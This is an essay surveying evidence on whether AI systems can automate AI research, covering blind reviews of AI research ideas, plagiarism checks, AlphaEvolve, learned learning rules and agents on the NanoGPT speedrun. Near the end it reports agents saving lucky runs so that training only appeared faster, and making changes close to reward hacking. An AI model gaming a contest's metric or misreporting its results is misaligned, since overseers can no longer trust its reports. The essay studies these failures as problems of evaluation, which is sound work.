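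Any success would also need careful checking. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern 20-billion-weight model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names in place and 48% of the time with every name replaced, when guessing would give 50%. Each condition had only 60 trials, but the drop is large. Relativity was the exception, at 100% throughout, because its characteristic square-root formula is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. Relativity is therefore an awkward choice for a test that must rule out memory.

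### Wu's objection and Patel's reply

In November 2026 Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a metric before a system can improve it. Wu thinks that turning vague concepts into formal targets that a system can't game is "most of the game of making AGI" (AI with the full range of human abilities), and that mistakes in those targets take a lot of work to fix later. On this view, letting AI systems "automate data" doesn't help, because creating good data and practice environments is how these targets get defined.

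Patel replied that suitable metrics already exist, including the tests described above and the number of open mathematics problems a system can solve. Patel added that learning algorithms are general, so a real improvement in learning should show up on many metrics at once. Researchers invented the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the method then proved useful in many other areas. Patel also thinks that improving data requires machine-learning skills more than knowledge of any particular field.

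This answers much of Wu's objection. A single metric is easy to exploit, but a trick that raises the score on a translation test is unlikely to also speed up learning in an unfamiliar game. A company can let its automated researchers optimise some measures and hold others back as a check. The metrics can be imperfect as long as they don't all fail in the same way.

Both of Patel's examples are famous because they generalised. Many other ideas looked good on one test and then failed to generalise, and the examples don't show how often that happens. The transformer also showed its advantage within days of training. An idea that helps only at large scale would not show an advantage that early.

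An example with invented numbers shows how a search could miss a better method. With plenty of data, the part of the loss that more data can remove tends to shrink as a power of the amount of data. Suppose this part is 1/D^0.30 for the usual method and 1.2/D^0.34 for a new one, where D is the amount of data in billions of tokens.

| Training data (billions of tokens) | Usual method | New method | Difference |
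|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20% worse |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 9% worse |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 17% better |

At the largest size, the usual method would need almost twice as much data to match the new one. But a search that tested every idea on a billion tokens would have discarded the new method. Testing at two sizes helps, because the new method's deficit shrinks from 20% to 9%, and a researcher might notice the trend and extrapolate it. This works only if the trend is smooth and larger than the noise, and it fails for an ability that doesn't appear below a certain size.

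Time is a harder problem than scale for continual learning. If a method's benefit is that a system does its job better after six months, each test takes six months. A company can run a thousand such tests in parallel, but it gets only two rounds a year, and a search that builds on earlier results needs many rounds. It could shorten the tests by simulating the job, but the simulation would have to be accurate. Or it could use a quick substitute, such as testing whether a model keeps its old skills after a hundred updates. That test would have caught the forgetting O'Neill described, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned anything worth keeping.

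Air Street Press' account of Raileanu's talk gives the vacuum tube as a case in which no early score would have worked. Vacuum tubes made electronic computers possible, but people invented them to amplify radio signals, so anyone scoring inventions by how far they advanced computing would have rejected them. Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model judge which ideas people would find interesting and to keep those even if they have no use yet. This preserves more ideas but relies on the model's judgment of what is interesting.

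### Problems from outside the data centre

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) argues against rapid self-improvement on the grounds that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, which comes only from slow, laborious contact with the real world. If a company shut its automated researchers in a data centre, Reed argues, it would get systems that did better and better on its tests but disappointed everyone outside.

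For most jobs, Reed says, the training data describes the work but contains no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the big exception, since a program's text is the work itself. Better sample efficiency wouldn't make up for the missing records, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. Simulation wouldn't either where success depends on what customers will want, since that information doesn't exist until they choose.

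Reed then applies the argument to continual learning. Automated researchers couldn't tell which of two continual-learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on, like the one evolution had.

This argument is persuasive about finished skills but less so about finding a method of learning. An AI system won't become a good restaurant manager without a restaurant, or something very like one. But the people who invented the transformer didn't need records of every job it now helps with, because translation was varied enough to show that the design worked. An AI company also has plenty of real, months-long work of its own in software, research and customer support, and Reed acknowledges in a footnote that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. The company could develop a method on that work and then let the deployed system learn everything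 else on the job.

It is unclear whether a method chosen that way would carry over to restaurants. Raileanu's team has built a generator that can produce more than 400 million AI research tasks, and early results suggest that training on more of them, and more varied ones, improves performance on unseen problems. Those problems are still AI research, so the result doesn't cover Reed's examples. In September 2026 Millidge told Patel that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. But Millidge's explanation for a hypothetical stall in AI progress was close to Reed's. AI would be extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark, but a persistent gap would remain between practice environments and the world, and continual learning would still be unsolved.

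### Sample efficiency and continual learning in 2026

In 2026, AI systems became much faster at learning within a single task. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, and the gains weren't limited to the largest companies. A small team won the competition with a score of 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. The winning score on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle as it works on it. This adaptation is a form of learning after training ends, but it lasts only until the puzzle is finished.

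Learning during pretraining has improved less than falling costs suggest. Reed cites Anson Ho and Millidge for the view that most of the gain in intelligence per unit of computing comes from better data, which fits what Patel and Han found. Gains from better data don't show whether anyone can build a learner that needs as little data as a person.

Progress on continual learning has been in remembering more within a session. OpenAI's two settings and ARC Prize's alternative set-up preserve a model's reasoning for longer without changing its weights. In September, Millidge still counted continual learning among the problems that might hold AI back for a decade.

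AI systems have helped models learn from less data, mostly by generating training data. Language models write much of the synthetic data that has made pretraining more efficient, although Patel credits human researchers with inventing better ways to produce and filter it. GPT-6 Astra devised its own shorthand while playing a game, which helped it solve that game but did not help the next model. These contributions are still some way short of an AI system designing a better learner.

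### When a score stops tracking its goal

Anyone relying on a score for the missing capability should first check whether it changes when irrelevant details do. Replacing the names in the historical episodes removed a model's entire advantage, so the original result had measured whether the model recognized the episodes. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's result are a less clear example, because memory is arguably part of the capability, but a score that varies that much should be reported with a description of the set-up.

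Reading the answers that a test marks as wrong can also show whether the test itself is flawed. Physicists led from Yale University reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers by AI models on six widely used physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Some models had scored as low as 30%, but scores rose as high as 94% after the team repaired the flawed questions. An automated search for systems that scored well on the original tests would have rewarded them for reproducing the examiners' mistakes.

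The opposite error is to pass work that a user would reject. Reed notes that maintainers of software projects would turn down almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. If the test score rises while the share of solutions that maintainers accept stays flat, the higher score means little. For continual learning, the equivalent check is whether a system that scores better on retention tests also needs fewer corrections in its third month on a job than in its first.

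Schulman told Patel that when a new model comes out, users are astonished and call it AGI, but after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb to them.

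## Are AI-generated research ideas new and good?

Models can already write research proposals by the thousand, but a research idea can look better on the first day than after a month of work. People who think models lack novelty expect the proposals to rearrange published work and to fail when they stray from it. Testing this requires checking both whether the ideas are new and whether they work.

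In blind expert review, the easiest check, specialists score a mix of AI and human proposals without knowing which are which. But they have to guess whether a method would work, and they recognise an old idea only if they know the paper it came from. A deliberate search for earlier work catches more copies, but it can't prove that an idea is new or show whether it is useful. Carrying out the idea shows whether it works, at least at the scale of the experiment, but this takes far more effort and doesn't test originality, since a copied method can also work. Anyone who claims that a system had a new and good idea therefore needs both a search and an experiment.

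### What experts thought of the proposals

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large blind comparison of AI and human research ideas. It is now dated, because its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in June 2024. For the study, 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting a language model. Each proposal addressed one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. The team matched every human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, then had a language model rewrite them all in one style. In a small trial, experts could tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones no better than chance.

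In 298 reviews, 79 researchers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the human ideas 4.84. The AI average rose to 5.81 when Si, rather than the model, picked the ideas. The advantage in novelty held up under three statistical analyses. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas in the comparison were typical ideas from working researchers, often PhD students, rather than their best ones. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split the reviewers in half and used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By similar measures, reviewers of finished papers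 at two large AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

The AI system relied on volume. It read up to 120 related papers for each topic, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and the share of new ones was still falling as the system went on. This repetition weakens the case for replacing insight with many attempts. If one idea in 10,000 is valuable, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success only if they are all different. If only 5% are, they contain 1,500 distinct ideas, and the chance falls to about 14%. A stronger model may repeat itself less, but anyone relying on many attempts should first count how many are distinct.

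### What happened when people did the research

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas led to good research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

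| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance.

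Some AI proposals included experiments that were too expensive to run. One, on getting models to play people from different cultures, proposed recruiting native speakers to rate the answers, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer marked it down for that. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six of the AI ideas in this way. Excluding those six didn't change the result, so the dropped evaluations can't be the main explanation for it.

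Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis, while those who read the finished papers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or hadn't been compared with a strong alternative.

So the high scores in the 2024 result showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a proposal that would be exciting if it worked, which is much easier than doing research. Proposal scores were mostly poor predictors of the scores for finished projects. Among the AI ideas, proposals that reviewers found more exciting even tended to become less exciting papers. An automated researcher that chose its projects by how experts reacted to the proposals would often choose badly.

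The fall in novelty scores is odd, because a disappointing result doesn't make a method less new. Reviewers of the finished projects had a full paper and the code, and spent about 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 minutes in the first study. They may have noticed more similarities to existing work.

Even after their scores fell, the finished AI projects were roughly as novel as the human ones, though probably not as good. The AI ideas came from one of the strongest models of mid-2024, and the human ideas were ordinary ones from working researchers. But all of these projects were about prompting, and a new prompt is very different from a new learning method. This study can't show whether the same thing would happen with ideas that take months of training to test.

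### Copies that the reviewers missed

Expert reviewers can also miss copied ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Most of the documents were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the system in the 2024 study. The experts judged that 36% had taken all or much of their method from a few earlier papers without credit. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed this for 24% of the documents, and in most of the remaining cases Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach them. The experts judged only two documents completely original.

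One of the copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example of their system's work. It described a way to estimate how confident a language model is by comparing several of its answers. The method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step, with new names for the parts. For example, the weighted adjacency matrix was renamed a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the copying.

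These percentages have no human baseline, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask their experts to examine human proposals with the same suspicion. Many of those proposals would surely have overlapped with earlier work too. In the 2024 study, which covered both human and AI ideas, reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea wasn't new. Telling people to find plagiarism also encourages false alarms. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

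The evidence that automatic checks miss copied ideas is harder to dismiss. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When another model saw a proposal next to its source, it recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When it first had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised papers they gave it. The models could compare two methods but often couldn't find the right paper to compare. This was an easy test because each proposal had only one source.

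Copying matters less to a company trying to develop continual learning than to a journal, because the company can use an idea that works no matter who thought of it first. An idea copied from a forgotten paper loses the company time only if someone has already tried it properly and found that it fails, though that is a common reason for a paper to be forgotten.

Published papers don't seem to have become more original since researchers began using AI. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, compared 380,000 abstracts and titles of papers posted online between 2015 and 2025 and found that abstracts had been growing more alike. Similarity jumped in natural-language processing as soon as ChatGPT came out, probably because many researchers started writing about language models. GPT-5.4's ratings also showed no increase in the novelty of mathematical theorems, though Brand doesn't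 put much trust in them. There is reason to doubt such ratings, since earlier work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that model-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert ones do. Brand's data also mostly reflects how people used the models of 2023 to 2025, and many researchers probably used AI only to polish their prose.

### Systems that run the whole process

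If proposals are such a poor guide, an AI system should learn from experiments instead. In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, an early system for automating the whole research process. It generates an idea, searches for similar papers, edits existing code to test the idea, runs the experiment and drafts a paper. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats it as the clearest example of a system that links all these steps in software. Of the ten showcase papers that Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined, three had borrowed heavily from earlier work or copied it outright, and the researchers whose work had been used confirmed all three cases.

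A second version followed in 2025. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops are much easier to get into than the main conference. Si and colleagues complained that developers of such systems rely on automatic judges and occasionally submit hand-picked papers for peer review, which doesn't show how good the typical paper is.

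These systems ran experiments, but their developers didn't study how to use the results to get better ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes a batch of ideas in plain language. A model then turns each idea into changes to a working program, a cluster of computers runs the changed programs, and the scores go back to the model that proposed the ideas. In each later round, part of the batch combines the strengths of ideas that outscored the original program. The rest must be completely different from earlier ideas, and its share of the batch shrinks as the search goes on.

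The team tried this on two problems. The first was to improve the pretraining of a small language model within 25 minutes of training, and the second was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches another small model to solve mathematics problems. The pretraining search ran ten rounds of 80 ideas for each of three models. The human researchers in the 2025 study had needed about 4,400 hours to carry out 43 ideas.

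On the mathematics problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the trained model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford graduate class achieved on the same assignment. On pretraining, Claude Opus 4.5 found a recipe that reached the target in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, but people competing in the public speedrun had already cut the time to about 2.1 minutes.

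Both winning recipes were competent research of the kind a good student does, but neither contained anything like a new paradigm. Opus 4.5's recipe changed the network in several ways, used better settings, and averaged the model's weights from different points in training. Sonnet 4.5's recipe removed two standard parts of the original method and used carefully tuned settings.

Most of the ideas were bad. On pretraining, where lower loss is better, the starting program had a loss of 3.255. GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged 3.894, which is worse, but the best reached 3.170. This supports the first argument, that a system with mediocre judgment can still make progress if testing ideas takes few resources. GPT-5 also found better recipes when it saw the results of earlier ideas than when it wrote the same number of ideas without seeing any. But only Opus 4.5 kept improving over more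 rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped.

Retraining the model on its ideas' scores worked less well. Si and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an open model, Qwen3-30B, rewarding it according to how well each idea performed. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't. On the pretraining problem, 51 of the model's first 128 proposals were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end of training 119 of 128 were. Complicated ideas more often crashed and received no reward, so the model learned to propose simple ones. This is a serious flaw in a method for making discoveries, because a search for a missing capability needs only one exceptional idea, no matter how many others fail.

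The models had no access to a search engine, but they also proposed several ideas that closely resembled papers published in the previous three months. One was to reward a model for giving answers that differ from each other, and another was to mix each word's representation with those of the few words before it. If this work wasn't in the models' training data, the resemblance is better evidence of originality than any reviewer's score, because human experts had independently judged the same ideas worth publishing. However, some of it may have reached the training data through earlier drafts or online discussion. None of the experiments showed whether the winning ideas would still help at a larger scale.

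The models in that study dated from late 2025, and the leading models have improved greatly since. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Patel. That figure shows how much of the work the company trusted to Claude, but not whether Claude's ideas were new. Mathematics provides clearer evidence, because a proof settles whether an idea works and experts had spent decades looking for the same answers. Since the results of autumn 2026, the claim that models can't have ideas that are new to everyone is no longer plausible. It is still uncertain whether such ideas are enough for a new paradigm.

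### Could someone have built the transformer earlier?

Patel thinks AI-generated research ideas are new and good. The main example is Douglas's claim that the transformer could have arrived two years earlier. Douglas hasn't finished the essay arguing this, but the history is easy to check.

Older translation systems mostly used recurrence, reading a sentence one word at a time and carrying a running summary forward. Attention lets a model look directly at all the words and give more weight to the relevant ones. By 2017, the best translation systems already used both. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) kept attention but dropped recurrence and convolution (which processes a text in small overlapping windows). The resulting system beat the best earlier ones on English-to-German translation by a clear margin. The largest training run took three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs),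 so testing the idea took little compute.

Most of the other parts had already appeared:

| Part | What it does | First appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in translation | Lets the model look back at every word of the original sentence | September 2014 |
| Repeated attention over stored text, with signals for position | Lets the model consult a text several times without rereading it in order | March 2015 |
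| Residual connections | Let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it | December 2015 |
| Attention within one text | Relates each word to other words in the same text | January 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | July 2016 |

The transformer paper came out in June 2017. Two years earlier, three of these five parts didn't exist yet, though there were rougher versions of some of them. Highway networks, from May 2015, did much the same job as residual connections, and batch normalisation was already available, although it suits text less well. Somebody could perhaps have built a crude transformer in 2015, but the parts used in the real one weren't all available until the summer of 2016, about a year before the paper. Douglas's claim of two years is a little high, but saving even one year would matter a lot if automated researchers could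 do it repeatedly.

The last step was also harder than it looks, because removing recurrence meant adding signals for the position of each word. Attention by itself ignores word order, so without those signals it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A search that tested one change at a time would have rejected the removal of recurrence because it made the translations worse.

Testing changes in pairs would have solved this problem, but larger combinations quickly become too numerous to search. Suppose the literature of 2016 contained 200 techniques worth trying, which form 19,900 pairs. If each test took an hour on one GPU, ten GPUs could test every pair in about twelve weeks. Testing every combination of five, of which there are about 2.5 billion, would take the same ten GPUs nearly 29,000 years. So a search through combinations needs either a good sense of which ones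 to try, or a series of small changes that mostly improve results as they are added. Most of the changes leading to the transformer were of this kind, since attention was already improving translation systems that still had recurrence.

### Loose ends and missing concepts

The broader claim is that computer scientists and neuroscientists have published huge numbers of methods like this, which nobody tested properly or which failed on the hardware of the time and might work now. Even if very few combinations of these methods are any good, automated researchers could try far more of them than people have time for.

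How much this would help depends on the kind of experiment. Trying a strange idea on a small model takes a lot of a researcher's time but very little computing. People tend to skip such experiments, and automated researchers would make them easier to run. Extra researchers don't help much with testing a small adjustment to the largest model, which takes little thought but a lot of computing. Lambert, who doubts that AI help will change what models are like, still expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution now that coding agents do so much of the engineering.

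The opposing view is that a new paradigm needs a concept that isn't in the literature, so joining and adapting existing ideas can't produce it. Zahavy's leap to a new axiom and Collins's argument that scientists have to invent new language are both versions of this view. Patel quotes another version from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems "can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

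Patel accepts that description but replies that it matters less for AI than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a concept like the group or the Cartesian grid is worth more to them than a long list of solved problems. AI companies want a recipe that trains better models, and they will use one even if nobody can explain it. Patel points out that the last fifteen years of progress in deep learning didn't need much new theory. This is a good answer for most AI research, but it is weaker for the missing capability, because those fifteen years of progress haven't produced it.

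The history of GPT counts against the missing-concept view, though it doesn't entirely support Patel. Radford's choice of next-token prediction was O'Neill's example of an intuitive jump, but the method was an old idea. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of English sentences around 1950. The transformer was already public too. Radford's contribution was to see that combining the two deserved a serious attempt. If the next paradigm is similar, its parts are already in the literature, and near-human systems mainly lack the judgment to pick them out.

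Examining past discoveries can't settle the dispute, because almost any of them can be described as a combination of older ideas. Even general relativity used a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 1850s. Einstein's new idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time, but people can still disagree about whether that was a new concept or a new connection between existing ones.

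A more useful experiment would train a strong model only on text from before the summer of 2016, give it the translation problem and a few hundred GPUs, and see whether it builds a transformer. This would be easier to run than the version with general relativity, since far more text survives from before 2016 than from before 1911. Translation scores would also show how close each attempt came. Repeated failure with a capable model would be strong evidence against Patel's side, because all the parts needed for a transformer already existed. Success would be weaker evidence for it, because everyone already agrees that the transformer used known parts, and an objector could still say that continual learning will need new ones.

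Only a test on an unsolved problem could show whether recombining earlier ideas is enough. Both sides would first agree on a target, such as a training method that needs half the usual data at several model sizes, and on a cutoff date for what counts as earlier work. Automated researchers and human teams would then work towards the target separately. Experts who didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced a successful method would search for its sources, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. If the automated researchers reached the target by joining ideas from a handful of earlier papers, recombination would have been enough. If they tried thousands of combinations and failed, and people then succeeded with a method whose central idea the experts couldn't find in any earlier work, that would be strong evidence that recombination isn't enough. The machines' failure alone wouldn't show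 this, since they might have had the right ideas and never tried combining them.

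## What AI systems have found when searching for better algorithms

The best-known system that uses language models to search for better algorithms is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a scorer, a second program that runs each candidate and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a high-scoring program from its store, along with a few others as inspiration.
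2. It shows them to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits to the code.
4. The scorer runs the edited program.
5. Programs that score well go into the store, where later rounds can build on them.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model, and cuts each multiplication into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing it than the one engineers had written. The scorer measured running times on matrix shapes from real use, and the team checked the best rule on shapes not used in the search. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

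Judging from those two numbers, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that, so a search can greatly improve one part of a system and barely affect the whole. But AlphaEvolve also found an improvement that experts had missed for decades, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, which goes back to Volker Strassen's work in 1969, took 49.

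AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during a search. The system keeps what it learns about the problem only in its stored programs, much like the shared log in the three-month project. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its model on the problem. After each batch of attempts, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, and the adjusted model produces the next batch. TTT-Discover used an open model, cost a few hundred dollars per problem, and set new records on almost every problem it was tried on, including a contest in writing fast GPU code.

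Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but in Si and colleagues' experiment it did not improve the best idea. TTT-Discover instead weights rewards exponentially. Suppose one version of a model earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, while another earns 3 on one attempt in ten and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.3, so ordinary training favors the first version. If training instead averages e^(2 × reward) and converts the result back to the original scale, the scores are 1 and about 1.9, so it favors the second.

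This is a very narrow form of continual learning. The model gets better at a problem while working on it, but the aim is only to solve that problem, not to carry anything over to the next.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind researchers came closer to searching for a new way to learn. People normally write the rules that reinforcement learning uses to update an agent. A typical rule has the agent predict its future reward, then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than predicted.

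The researchers replaced the written rule with a second neural network, which took an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input and produced targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, so the second network could determine what the agent learned to predict. Many agents then learned to play games using this network. The researchers calculated how a small change to the network would have affected the agents' later rewards, made the change that would have increased them, and repeated the process.

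The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed rules on 57 Atari games. It also worked well in games that weren't used in the search, and using a more varied set of games in the search produced a better rule.

The search involved no language model and no research judgment after it started, yet it found a better learning rule than specialists had written over several decades. This result is the strongest evidence in this area against the idea that finding a learning method requires learning like a person. It also supports Patel's claim that improvements in learning tend to show up on several measures at once.

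But people had already chosen which part of the agent to leave open to the search, what information the second network would receive, and which games to use. The games give a score within minutes, and the search evaluates a rule over a fairly short run of updates, while the benefit of continual learning might take months to appear. The rule it found is also for playing games, where an agent can practise as much as needed, so the rule falls far short of a child's ability to learn from a few examples.

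### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of how much ordinary AI progress takes a deep idea, which none of these searches shows. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. They must use eight GPUs of a fixed type but may change almost everything else about the training. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

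METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a classification of those records in April 2026. One of its researchers went through the code for each record with an AI coding agent and graded how non-obvious its idea was. Updating a software library counted as shallow, and adjusting the amount of text per training step in three phases counted as moderate. A deep idea was either new or a surprising use of something from another area, such as a method that gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. The clearest breakthrough was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights) that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

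Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about a 21-fold speedup, and deep ideas and breakthroughs gave a further factor of about 1.5. If every doubling of speed counts equally, the shallow and moderate ideas produced nearly nine-tenths of the progress.

That share overstates what shallow ideas achieved, because much of the hard thinking had happened elsewhere. Methods that contributors took unchanged from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 3.0-fold from methods they adapted from earlier work and 1.6-fold from ideas that originated in the speedrun. One record came from switching to a newly released library for computing attention, which made training about 30% faster. Switching was easy because the hard work had gone into building the library. Importing methods unchanged became less common as contributors caught up with published research. Only one of the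 first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

METR later estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one. Two prolific contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them spent about 20 hours looking for the first sign of an improvement behind a single record, while a late record took ten minutes once the idea was clear.

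Contributors mostly found ways to reach the target with less computation. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, everything else, such as running the same calculations faster, gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup from 2024 to 2026. The contest is therefore more relevant to the search for a better learner than a pure software engineering contest would be.

### The first AI records

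Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent made communication between GPUs more efficient, another merged several steps of a calculation into one, and a third improved how the code used memory. The fourth, Station, adjusted the training schedule. It also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

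METR graded all four of the agents' records as shallow to moderate, and none as an invention. It warned against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, since a random sample of four recent human records would have looked much the same. It is also unclear how much people guided the agents, or how many attempts failed before each success.

Tests of agents working alone avoid some of these problems. Intology, the company behind one of the four agents, published one such test, NanoGPT-Bench, in May 2026. It measures how much of the human contestants' progress an agent can recover. Agents recovered 9.3%, mostly by tuning settings.

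### What agents can buy with $10,000

In July 2026, METR compared the cost of AI agents and people. Based on interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, it put the cost of a 1% speedup at about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPUs, to improve on a record from March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only appeared to speed up training. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had saved the lucky runs, so their gains vanished when METR repeated the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, roughly the gain from one or two typical human records. By then, people had put about 1,650 hours of work into the speedrun, worth around $250,000.

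METR summarized each model's performance as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speedup. The agent is the better buy only below that budget, which was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The figure for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

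Agents found some improvements early, then fewer and fewer. METR compares this to picking apples from the lower branches. A second picker of the same height doesn't get many more apples. Similarly, if an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, running it twice gives much less than twice the gain. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, but they were largely different combinations of the same few settings.

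The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the surviving changes and would have accepted those responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest were close to reward hacking. One change stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, which helps only in this contest. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", though GPT-5.5 found a faster way to feed text to the GPUs by studying where its own runs lost time.

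### Stronger models and longer runs

Newer models have done much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and started from a well-tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%.

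None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, but they differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models tried an idea once, got a bad result because of chance or their own bug, and never tried it again. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, kept small gains that might add up, and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. The step from recurrence to the transformer required such a pair.

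The 82% is compatible with Intology's 9.3% and METR's 1.5%. METR's agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times, while Prime Intellect's started from a recipe with much left to improve. Prime Intellect's models were also more capable and ran for longer. Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and needed more than a week for the rest. Memorization may also have helped, since cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model read in training. METR had found signs of such contamination when it started agents from an old speedrun record.

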